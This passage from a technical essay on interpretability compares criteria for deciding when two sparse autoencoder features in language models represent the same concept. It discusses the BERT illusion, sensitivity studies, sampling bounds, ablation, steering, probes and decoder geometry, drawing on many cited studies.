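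The same kind of test can separate features that look like duplicates. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports five features in a single SAE that are broadly about coffee and whose descriptions barely distinguish them. If the five are distinct, there should be phrases that activate one but not the other four, and a researcher can look for them.

### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning against trusting a single dataset is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied a language model released in 2018. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in the final layer at a special token that represents the whole sentence.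 They then chose neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

For example, neuron 221's top sentences among the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only these would label the neuron "questions about songs". In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium in 2006, a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, or a record contract for the band Queen in 2010. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

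Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set was a neuron's top sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%), so a neuron's top sentences from a given source usually had something in common. But the pattern often changed with the source, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources.

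Random directions produced the same illusion. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of 33 directions (82%), and the patterns covered about seven of the top ten sentences, as they did for neurons. So a clear pattern among those sentences is not evidence that BERT uses a particular neuron for anything. In an image network, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that random directions matched far fewer concepts than neurons did.

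Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- The four sources differ so much that a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which one a sentence came from, using only BERT's internal state. Each source therefore covers its own region of the space of internal states, and the top sentences in any direction come from a different region each time.
- BERT gives similar sentences similar internal states. The sentences that lie furthest along a direction are often close neighbours of each other, so they resemble one another even if the direction itself stands for nothing.
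- People see patterns too readily. For 11 of the 29 random sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other didn't. Counting each person's judgement separately, about a third of the readings of random sets found one.

Some patterns did hold across all four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for between 23% and 30% of pairs in any one source, and for 1.9% in all four sources at once, where chance would produce almost none. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a direction that tracks a concept in only one source a dataset-level concept, as opposed to a global one.

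On the view that features must agree outside the dataset, "questions about songs" is the wrong label for neuron 221, although it fits the Quora questions. However, the figure of 2.5 patterns may overstate how varied the neurons are. In 62% of comparisons between two sources, all ten top sentences from one source activated the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other. A single threshold for all four sources could therefore exclude the weaker source and its pattern from the activation set.

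### What later work finds for SAE features

BERT's neurons have some activation on every sentence, whereas training pushes SAE features to be inactive on most inputs. SAE features might therefore be less prone to the illusion. Later studies have mostly looked for a related fault, in which a feature is inactive on inputs that seem to belong with the ones that activate it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. They collected 15 activating examples for each feature and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write ten similar texts. The feature's measured sensitivity is the share of those ten texts that activated it. The language model was not given a label for the feature, so a bad label can't explain a low result. In early trials, adding an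 automatically generated label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on five or fewer of their ten new texts, including 23 that were active on two or fewer. Chance can't explain these results, even with only ten texts per feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would have a 0.16% chance of activating on five or fewer, which would produce about two such features among 1,347.

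Tian and colleagues ran a blinded check of whether the new texts were poor imitations. Human judges saw several activating examples of a feature and one more text, and rated how well that text fitted. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". By human standards, the features failed to activate on texts that belonged with the examples.

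Sensitivity also fell as the number of features grew in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. On the same layer of Gemma, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one.

These averages cover only features that passed two filters. A feature needed at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens of text, and it had to stay active on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues cut them down to a few words on either side. The filters removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million, so the results largely exclude rare features and features that depend on a long context. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests rare features in top-k SAEs on paraphrases of texts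 that activate them. It also checks how often a feature activates on paraphrases of unrelated text, because a feature that was active on everything would have perfect sensitivity.

High sensitivity wouldn't help the analyst choose between "German" and "complaint". A language model that saw messages 1 to 5 and wrote ten more like them would most likely write ten German complaints, and both G and C would activate on all of them. Texts that resemble the examples in every respect can reveal gaps in a feature's coverage, but to separate the two labels, the analyst needs texts that have only one of the two properties.

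Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed the language and script of sentences while keeping their meaning. Serbian suits this purpose because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne then selected SAE features from Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. The miss rate is how often such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

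| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except the Serbian Cyrillic one. The comparison with English and Russian somewhat exaggerates the problem, since Karne chose the features for being active in those two languages. But that can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, neither of which Karne used to select features. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training. The model may also have recognised the Olympic theme through a more general feature that the study did not examine.

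On a strict reading of the view, a feature that doesn't activate on mentions of Olympic athletes in Serbian Cyrillic stands for a different concept from one that does. Most people would say instead that both stand for the same concept and that the first detects it imperfectly. But calling the failure to activate an error assumes that the feature stands for Olympic athletes, and its activations alone don't establish that, because "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic" fits them better.

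### How much agreement a sample can establish

Testing every input is impossible, so researchers have to rely on samples. Suppose that G and C agree on all of n randomly chosen inputs. Let d be the true disagreement rate, that is, the share of all inputs of this kind on which they differ. The probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is (1 − d)ⁿ. The largest d for which this probability is still at least 5% solves

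(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than this bound. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They warn against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

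| Inputs without a disagreement | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The bottom row is misleadingly reassuring for features that are rarely active. Suppose two features are each active on about one input in 500. Each would be active on about 20 of 10,000 inputs, and on nearly all the rest they would agree only because both were inactive. Any two rare features agree on nearly all inputs in this way, even one for giraffes and one for chess openings.

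It is more informative to count only the inputs that activate at least one of the two features. If a sample contains 20 of these and the features agree on all 20, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 13.9% of such inputs. The share of these inputs that activate both features is the IoU of the two activation sets, so the IoU is at least about 0.86 with the same confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 such inputs, and therefore about 150,000 inputs in all. The company's ten messages include only five such inputs, so even if they were a random sample, G and C could disagree on up to 45% of the messages that activate either of them.

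The bounds also assume that someone picked the pair of features before looking at the results. An SAE with 16,384 features contains over 134 million pairs. A pair that disagrees on 14% of its active inputs still has about a 5% chance of showing no disagreement in a sample of 20, so a search through all the pairs could turn up many false matches. A match found by searching needs another test on fresh inputs.

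Such a bound does not cover kinds of input that the sample lacks or barely includes. Karne cites estimates that Serbian accounts for 0.2% to 0.27% of web pages and that about 30% of Serbian text is in Cyrillic. A random sample of 10,000 web pages would then contain six to eight in Serbian Cyrillic, and probably none of them would activate a feature that is active on one page in 500. Two features could disagree on every Serbian Cyrillic page that activates either of them, and the sample would almost certainly miss the disagreement. Drawing a separate sample for each kind of input that matters, and calculating a bound from each, solves this problem.

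Texts written to separate two features don't support such a bound, because they aren't a random sample of anything. But they are much more likely to reveal a disagreement, and under this view one disagreement is enough to conclude that the features differ.

### Which inputs count

The view requires agreement on all admissible inputs, so everything depends on what that includes. For the company's features, there are at least four kinds of candidate:

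- **Natural:** messages that customers have sent or will send.
- **Edited:** real messages with one thing changed, such as message 1 translated into English.
- **Synthetic:** messages that a language model writes to order.
- **Adversarial:** texts that someone has searched for or optimised to activate one feature and not the other.

If two features must agree on every possible input to be the same concept, few pairs will be. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, which makes about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Two features that agreed on every sentence anyone has ever written would probably still differ on some of these sequences, and that seems a poor reason to call them different concepts.

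Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, went even further from ordinary text. For each of 924 neurons in BERT, they started from a random input and adjusted it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The input could take any numerical values, so it didn't have to correspond to a word. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for each neuron's most activating real word. They also generally bore little resemblance to real words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15, while "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67.

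Baeumel and colleagues conclude that labels drawn from real words are unfaithful, since words reach only about 3% of what a neuron can do. That follows only if the optimised inputs count towards the neuron's concept. BERT never receives them in use, because everything a user types becomes a sequence of tokens from its vocabulary. One could equally conclude that a neuron's response to them has no bearing on its concept, just as a bathroom scale's reading under a ten-tonne load has no bearing on what it measures. The experiment shows that the two sets of inputs give very different results, but not which set should determine the concept.

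Limiting the test to natural inputs can exclude too much. If the company never receives English complaints, the messages that separate G from C are not natural for it, and the view becomes the same as the extensional one. Edited and synthetic inputs fill such gaps, but they can change a feature's activation in unintended ways. Tian and colleagues found that many features stopped activating on their own examples when these were shortened, even though the word that had activated the feature was still there. If the shortened texts had been the only test, those features would have seemed not to respond to their own concepts.

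Carnap allowed every case that someone can describe without contradiction, even if the laws of nature exclude it. He acknowledged that some of these cases have no settled classification. Karl has no settled view about whether a creature halfway between a man and a lion is a "Mensch" (a human being), because the question has never mattered to him. Carnap calls this intensional vagueness. Labels are vague in the same way, since nobody can say whether ten random tokens amount to a complaint. A feature still has a definite activation on those tokens, but if nobody can say whether the label applies, the activation can neither confirm the label nor count against it. Strings that no one could classify are therefore a poor test of a label, though they can still show that two features are different functions.

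Beyond that, the choice probably has to depend on what the label is for. A company that sorts its mail with G and C needs them to be reliable on messages customers might send. Someone who uses a feature to detect deception by a model, or fraud by users, has to expect inputs from people trying to avoid detection, so adversarial texts count as well. The same two features could then be interchangeable for sorting mail but not for catching fraud.

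This dependence on a domain resembles the dependence on a dataset that was a problem for the extensional view. But a domain, such as "messages that customers might send in German or English", is a description rather than a list, so it covers messages that nobody has written yet, and anyone can draw a new sample from it. Carnap made a comparable choice explicit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later proposed adding meaning postulates to a language to restrict which state-descriptions count as possible. A postulate that no bachelor is married rules out the troublesome combination in Quine's example, but someone has to stipulate that postulate.

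The analyst must also choose the domain before looking at the results. If they exclude Serbian Cyrillic after finding that C is inactive on complaints written in it, they have made the label impossible to refute.

A label can state the chosen domain, such as "complaint, in German and English customer messages". Karne similarly concludes that an automatic label is a claim about a feature's behaviour on its best-represented inputs and doesn't guarantee anything about the concept in general. The three descriptions of neuron 221 also no longer conflict once each has a domain. For example, "questions about the meaning of songs" describes the neuron's strongest activators among Quora questions, and "sentences that begin with a date" describes its strongest activators among the encyclopedia passages.

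Fixing a domain also makes counting easier. Agreement on every input in the domain is transitive, so features fall into separate groups. Approximate agreement also works tolerably well, because disagreement rates can at most add up. If features A and B differ on 1% of the domain's inputs, and B and C differ on another 1%, then A and C differ on at most 2%. These rates must be shares of the same collection of inputs, so a rare feature needs a domain with many texts that activate it.

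Naming a domain makes labels longer, and a feature directory with thousands of qualified labels is harder to search. More seriously, researchers often don't know where a label stops holding until someone has tested it there. A reader of the label "Olympic athletes" would have had no reason to expect trouble with Serbian Cyrillic. The domain given for an untested label should therefore include only the kind of text its author looked at, which for most SAE features is a sample of ordinary, mainly English web text.

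## The view that two features must have the same effects

The views covered so far compare features by the inputs that activate them. But an active feature also changes what happens later in the network. On the functional view, two features stand for the same concept exactly when they cause the same changes.

Suppose the company uses a language model with features G and C to draft replies to its messages. When active, G makes German words more probable in the draft, and C makes an apology more probable. Both are active on messages 1 to 5, so the model answers all five with an apology in German. If the analyst removes G's contribution, the draft becomes an apology in English. If the analyst removes C's instead, the draft stays in German but no longer apologizes. The analyst can therefore tell the features apart using only messages already on file.

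### Ablation and steering

Ablation means removing a feature's contribution and measuring how the output changes. For an SAE feature, it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on an input x and stop at the SAE's layer, where the internal state is h.
2. Use the SAE's encoder to find the feature's activation zᵢ.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, which gives h − zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is its decoder direction.
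4. Run the remaining layers from this new state and compare the output with that of a normal run.

The output is a list of logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The feature's effect on x is

Δᵢ(x) = logits(h − zᵢdᵢ) − logits(h)

If ablating C lowers the logit of "sorry" by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of "sorry" fall by a factor of e², or about 7. The size of the effect depends on how active the feature is. On message 4, the mild note about a late parcel, C's activation is 0.3, compared with 0.9 on the other complaints, so ablation changes the state by only a third as much.

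Ablation does nothing on an input where the feature is inactive. To see what effect the feature would have there, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the state, usually at every token. On message 6, which praises the company, steering with C might make the model apologise to the customer, while steering with G might make it thank the customer in German.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on some range of inputs, while steering suggests it is sufficient in some context. The paper also warns that both can put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so the effects need testing on many prompts and against controls. Ablating one feature can miss a role it shares with others, because the others make up for the loss. Steering avoids this problem, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) points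 out, but researchers have to choose its strength, usually by rule of thumb.

### Reading a decoder direction as a list of words

Estimating a feature's effect from the weights alone takes less computation. Most layers of a language model add their results to a running state, so what a feature adds to it tends to persist to the end. The model's last step computes the logit of each token t as uₜ·h, where h is the final state after rescaling and uₜ is that token's list of weights. If we ignore the rescaling, the feature's direct contribution to the logit of t is zᵢ(uₜ·dᵢ).

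Researchers can therefore rank the whole vocabulary by uₜ·dᵢ and read the top of the list, a method called the logit lens. For G, the list might begin with "und" and "nicht", and for C with "sorry" and "leider" (unfortunately). The method requires no input text, but it leaves out everything that later layers compute from the feature.

### Input features and output features

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* warned early on that a label based on a neuron's activations may be a poor guide to its effects. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons often failed to match even the activations (300 of the most confident labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50). The study also tested whether the neurons carry the labelled concept through to the output. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, then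 giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

On most tasks, neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the right concept did no better at this than randomly chosen neurons. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences did much better, and in the first layer the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So the result casts more doubt on the labels than on activations as evidence. Producing these effects also required changing hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

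SAE features have larger individual effects, but those effects often don't match what activates the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) computes two scores for 100 features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Both scores start from the feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens.

- The **input score** is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also among those 20.
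- The **output score** measures how far steering promotes the 20 tokens. The model reads "In my experience," with and without strong steering. In each case, the researchers take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest, and multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase from one case to the other.

In the first half of the network, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

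One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call the first kind input features and the second kind output features.

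A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. The "primary" feature does, but the score doesn't capture this effect because "school" isn't among the feature's top 20 tokens. Another feature, with "contact" at the top of its list, made the model write "lenses". On the functional view, these features might stand for something like "the last word was 'primary'", a fact the model uses to predict the next word.

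Filtering features by output score improved steering on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (1.2-fold). They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to an earlier study's lower scores for unfiltered features.

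### Labels based on outputs

If a feature's effects matter, its label should describe them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of writing such labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One gives a language model the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit-lens list. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and gives the language model the tokens whose logits change most.

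Each label was tested against both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and some that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge saw the label and three sets of texts, each written by the model under study while a different feature was amplified. The label passed if the judge picked the set written while the labeled feature was amplified, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

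Labels based on activating inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test. For Gemma 2's main SAE features, the usual input-based labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for the logit-lens labels. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

For example, one feature was active on text about competition in business and promoted words about war. Together, these facts suggest the use of "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output-based label was a more general version of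 the input-based one, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

Feature C would have two labels that make sense together but name different concepts. The inputs that activate it suggest "complaint", and its effects suggest "apology". On a purely functional view, the label has to be "apology" or a description of the feature's role, such as "an apology is due".

A feature's effects can also be used to label it when there are no recorded activations to go on. Up to 29% of the features in some of Gemma 2's SAEs are "dead", meaning they were inactive on every input in the reference dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based evidence to write prompts for a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features that read the model's running state and 9% of those that read the output of its MLP layers (layers that process each token separately). Most of the successful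 prompts consisted of a standard opening marker and a single token. The features they activated could therefore be distinguished by their effects before anyone had seen them active.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a version of the approach for models that take pictures as input. The method gives the model a blank white image, adds a feature's decoder direction to the internal state of the model's vision component, and prompts the model to describe the image.

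### Effects on attention

A list of promoted words still covers only part of what a feature does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of weight vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the running state and a decoder vector that writes to it. They compare the encoder vector with the vectors that represent input tokens, and the decoder vector with the vectors that score possible output tokens.

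They also compare the decoder vector with the weights of the next attention layer. Attention moves information between positions in a text. At each position, every attention head (one of several units in the layer) computes a query and compares it with a key from each position so far. The better the match, the more information the head copies from that position. By changing queries or keys, a feature can affect which positions the model copies information from without promoting any particular word. For instance, C might direct attention to the name of the broken product when the model writes its reply.

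Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 models qualified by the decoder test. The exact share depends on cutoffs they chose by inspection, but the trend across layers was stable when they varied the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share qualifying by the decoder test rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. The share qualifying by the encoder test was highest in the first layers and negligible after the first third.

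Gemma showed no such split, because it uses the same token vectors for input and output. The shared vectors probably also explain the odd result for "primary". A feature that detects the word in an early layer can have a decoder direction close to that word's vector, so the logit lens lists "primary" even though the model predicts "school" next.

Ablation supported these readings. Liu and Deng paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same place and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing the semantic feature had a larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Features identified from the weights as affecting queries changed attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as their partners did, and those identified as affecting keys by at least 9 times as much. Two features with the same list of promoted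 words could therefore still have different effects.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal state. Many probes consist of a direction w and score a state h as w·h. If a probe can distinguish complaints from praise, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with factual statements. Gemma 2 9B had to say whether each statement was true or false, under an instruction to answer incorrectly. A probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On a state rebuilt by the SAE, the probe's score is, apart from a constant,

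z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

so the researchers ranked features by the size of w·dᵢ. They also ranked them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature. Of the top 100 features in each ranking, only 12 were in both, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The probe shift is the relative change in the probe's score.

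| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign of general damage. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which shows that the model depends on the information the probe reads.

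The top row suggests why alignment was a poor guide. A feature contributes zᵢ(w·dᵢ), so one that is perfectly aligned but rarely active contributes little. Tiwari and colleagues got much better results from the same probe once they took activation into account. Their evidence comes from one model, one layer and one kind of question, but it supports the functional view by showing that a feature can carry information about truth that hardly affects whether the model answers "True".

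### One feature, many effects

The functional view assumes that a feature has a particular effect to compare. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how consistent such effects are. They used Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs trained on the state after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features: one ReLU, one top-k, and one Matryoshka Batch TopK, which is a variant of top-k.

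The study examined two roles that features can play. A value-like feature is tied to stable information, such as Paris being in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The value-like features came from a test in which changing the right features makes the model place Paris in Japan while keeping other facts about the city the same. The pointer-like features came from four tasks: copying from a random sequence, assigning made-up labels to groups of words, applying rules about fictional categories, and translating single words. Translation is a mixed case because it also depends on stored vocabulary. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and did so consistently across different prompts.

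The pointer-like features affected performance on the tasks. In the top-k SAE, ablating all nine features for the labelling task at once reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

To measure consistency, Hoang and colleagues ablated one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active. They compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so that reconstruction errors would not affect the result. Each context gave one list of logit changes, Δ. They scaled every Δ to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. If all the effects point the same way, the average is 1. If two of four effects point one way and two the opposite way, the average is −1/3, since two of the six pairs score 1 and four score −1. A high average means the feature has a single stable direction of effect.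 Where the average was low, they checked for simpler patterns, such as effects along one line in both directions, a few distinct clusters, or variation within a small number of dimensions.

Few features had a stable direction. These are the results for value-like features with at least eight usable contexts:

| SAE | Features | One stable direction | A few dimensions | Line or clusters | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
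|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 12 | 6,620 |
| Top-k | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 11 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 3 | 1,211 |

Of the 239 pointer-like features across all tasks and SAEs, three had one stable direction, three varied within a few dimensions, 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the patterns. About 19% of value-like features had effects that varied within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of pointer-like ones, but a single stable direction was rare in both groups.

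Ablation always changes the state at layer 12 along the feature's decoder direction, and the later layers turn that same change into different effects depending on the prompt. But the figures may exaggerate how inconsistent features are in general. Scaling every effect to length 1 gives a negligible effect as much weight as a large one. Layer 12 is also near the middle of the network, before the layers where Arad and colleagues found most output features.

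A feature's effects can also change with the strength of steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model. The texts that activated it suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Moderate steering replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and stronger steering removed them entirely. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, although a similar switch in Gemma 2 was cleaner. A planned search through 50 Qwen features found no further coherent switches. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because steering strong enough to change the model's style had already degraded its text.

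Even the sign of an effect can be hard to predict. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a coefficient used to select features with the measured effect of steering, and the two had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the setting.

If a feature's effect depends so much on context, perhaps it has no single role, and then its concept can't be identified on the functional view. A defender can answer that a role is more general than a list of words. G might promote "Tag" after "Guten" and "Dank" after "Vielen". These effects point in different directions, but "makes the reply German" describes both. Hoang and colleagues similarly explain that their pointer-like features have to raise different logits to copy "apple" and to copy "car", even if the operation is the same.

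Two features can be compared even if neither has consistent effects. G and C have the same effects if Δ is the same for both in each context, however much it varies between contexts. As with activations, researchers have to decide which contexts count. They could reasonably exclude extreme steering strengths, since these produce states that the model never reaches in normal use. They can also measure and report how consistent a feature's effects are, and *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict this before anyone steers the feature.

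This reply works best when someone can state the general role. Nobody has done so for most of the features in the Hoang study, and some may have no role simpler than a long list of contexts and effects. We can still use the functional view to decide whether two such features are the same, but not to give them a useful label.

### Different inputs, same effect

A smoke alarm and a carbon monoxide alarm can make the same noise, but they detect different things. Similarly, two features can have the same effects but be active on different inputs. If a feature active on refund requests had exactly the same effect on replies as C, then on a purely functional view "refund request" and "complaint" would be the same concept.

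*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a real pattern of this kind, called feature sharding. Two features in one SAE have almost the same decoder direction but different encoder vectors, and are active in different contexts. In one example, two features that concerned determiners (words such as "the" and "this") were active in different contexts but had similar effects when the researchers intervened on them.

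Here the functional view seems to give a sensible answer, since it's natural to say that the SAE has split one concept between two features. The answer depends on the experiment, though. Steering would show that the two have similar effects, but a comparison of ablations across inputs would not, because ablating either does nothing where only the other is active. (*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* puts a limit on this: *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that, in a linear approximation, the similarity of two features' ablation effects can't exceed their co-activation, a score for how closely their activation patterns agree.)

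For the alarms, most people would want to count causes as well as effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise hold that a feature's concept depends on both how inputs activate it and how it changes outputs. On this view, C and the refund feature are different concepts, as they should be. But the two determiner features are then different as well, unless we describe them as partial detectors of the same thing. The choice depends on whether the purpose is to control the model, where the feature's effect matters, or to monitor it, where what the feature detects matters.

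### Features with no effect

A smoke alarm's sensor would still detect smoke if someone cut the wire to the siren. Similarly, if C were active on every complaint but nothing later in the network depended on it, "complaint" would still seem the right label. On a purely functional view, C would stand for nothing, or for the same concept as every other feature without effects. The extensional view has the corresponding problem with features that are never active.

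Defenders can reply that such features may be uncommon. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested 2,872 features across 32 layers of a Llama model, each associated with a single token. Ablating the feature lowered that token's logit in 88.3% of cases, and the change was larger than 0.1 in 69.7%. But these features were chosen because their decoder directions closely matched a token, so the figures probably overstate how often features in general measurably affect the output.

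It is also hard to establish that a feature has no effect. The feature might affect attention in a way that a next-word test misses, or other features might compensate when it is removed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in the Qwen model that could each be suppressed without harming recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, some of the text kept its grammar but had placeholders where the content should be. A strict detector found this in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the model's state by the same amount in random directions.

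Experimental mistakes can also hide an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a steering test on a small artificial network that gave an effect of exactly zero. The code treated the feature as pointing the same way as the concept it matched, but the feature pointed the opposite way, and a later step cut off the result. With the sign corrected, the effect was positive.

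None of this helps with a feature that really has no effect. The most natural response is to distinguish labelling a feature as one that detects complaints from labelling it as one the model uses to respond to them. Activations on suitable inputs can support the first label even if the second is false. A company could use such a feature to count complaints, but not to make the model apologise.

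## The view that two features must share a direction

On the geometric view, two features from the same layer of a network stand for the same concept exactly when they have the same decoder direction, regardless of which recorded inputs activate them. This criterion applies even to features that no input in the dataset activates and features that have no effect on the output, because they still have decoder directions.

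Comparing directions requires no labels and, once the SAEs are trained, no dataset. On this view, G and C stand for different concepts if their directions are nearly at right angles, even if the model never receives an English complaint. The view also agrees with the functional view about steering, since adding the same direction at the same strength changes the model's state in the same way, whichever SAE the direction came from. But a label isn't a vector, so comparing directions can't show which feature is the one for German.

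### Cosine similarity and one-to-one matching

Researchers compare two directions u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

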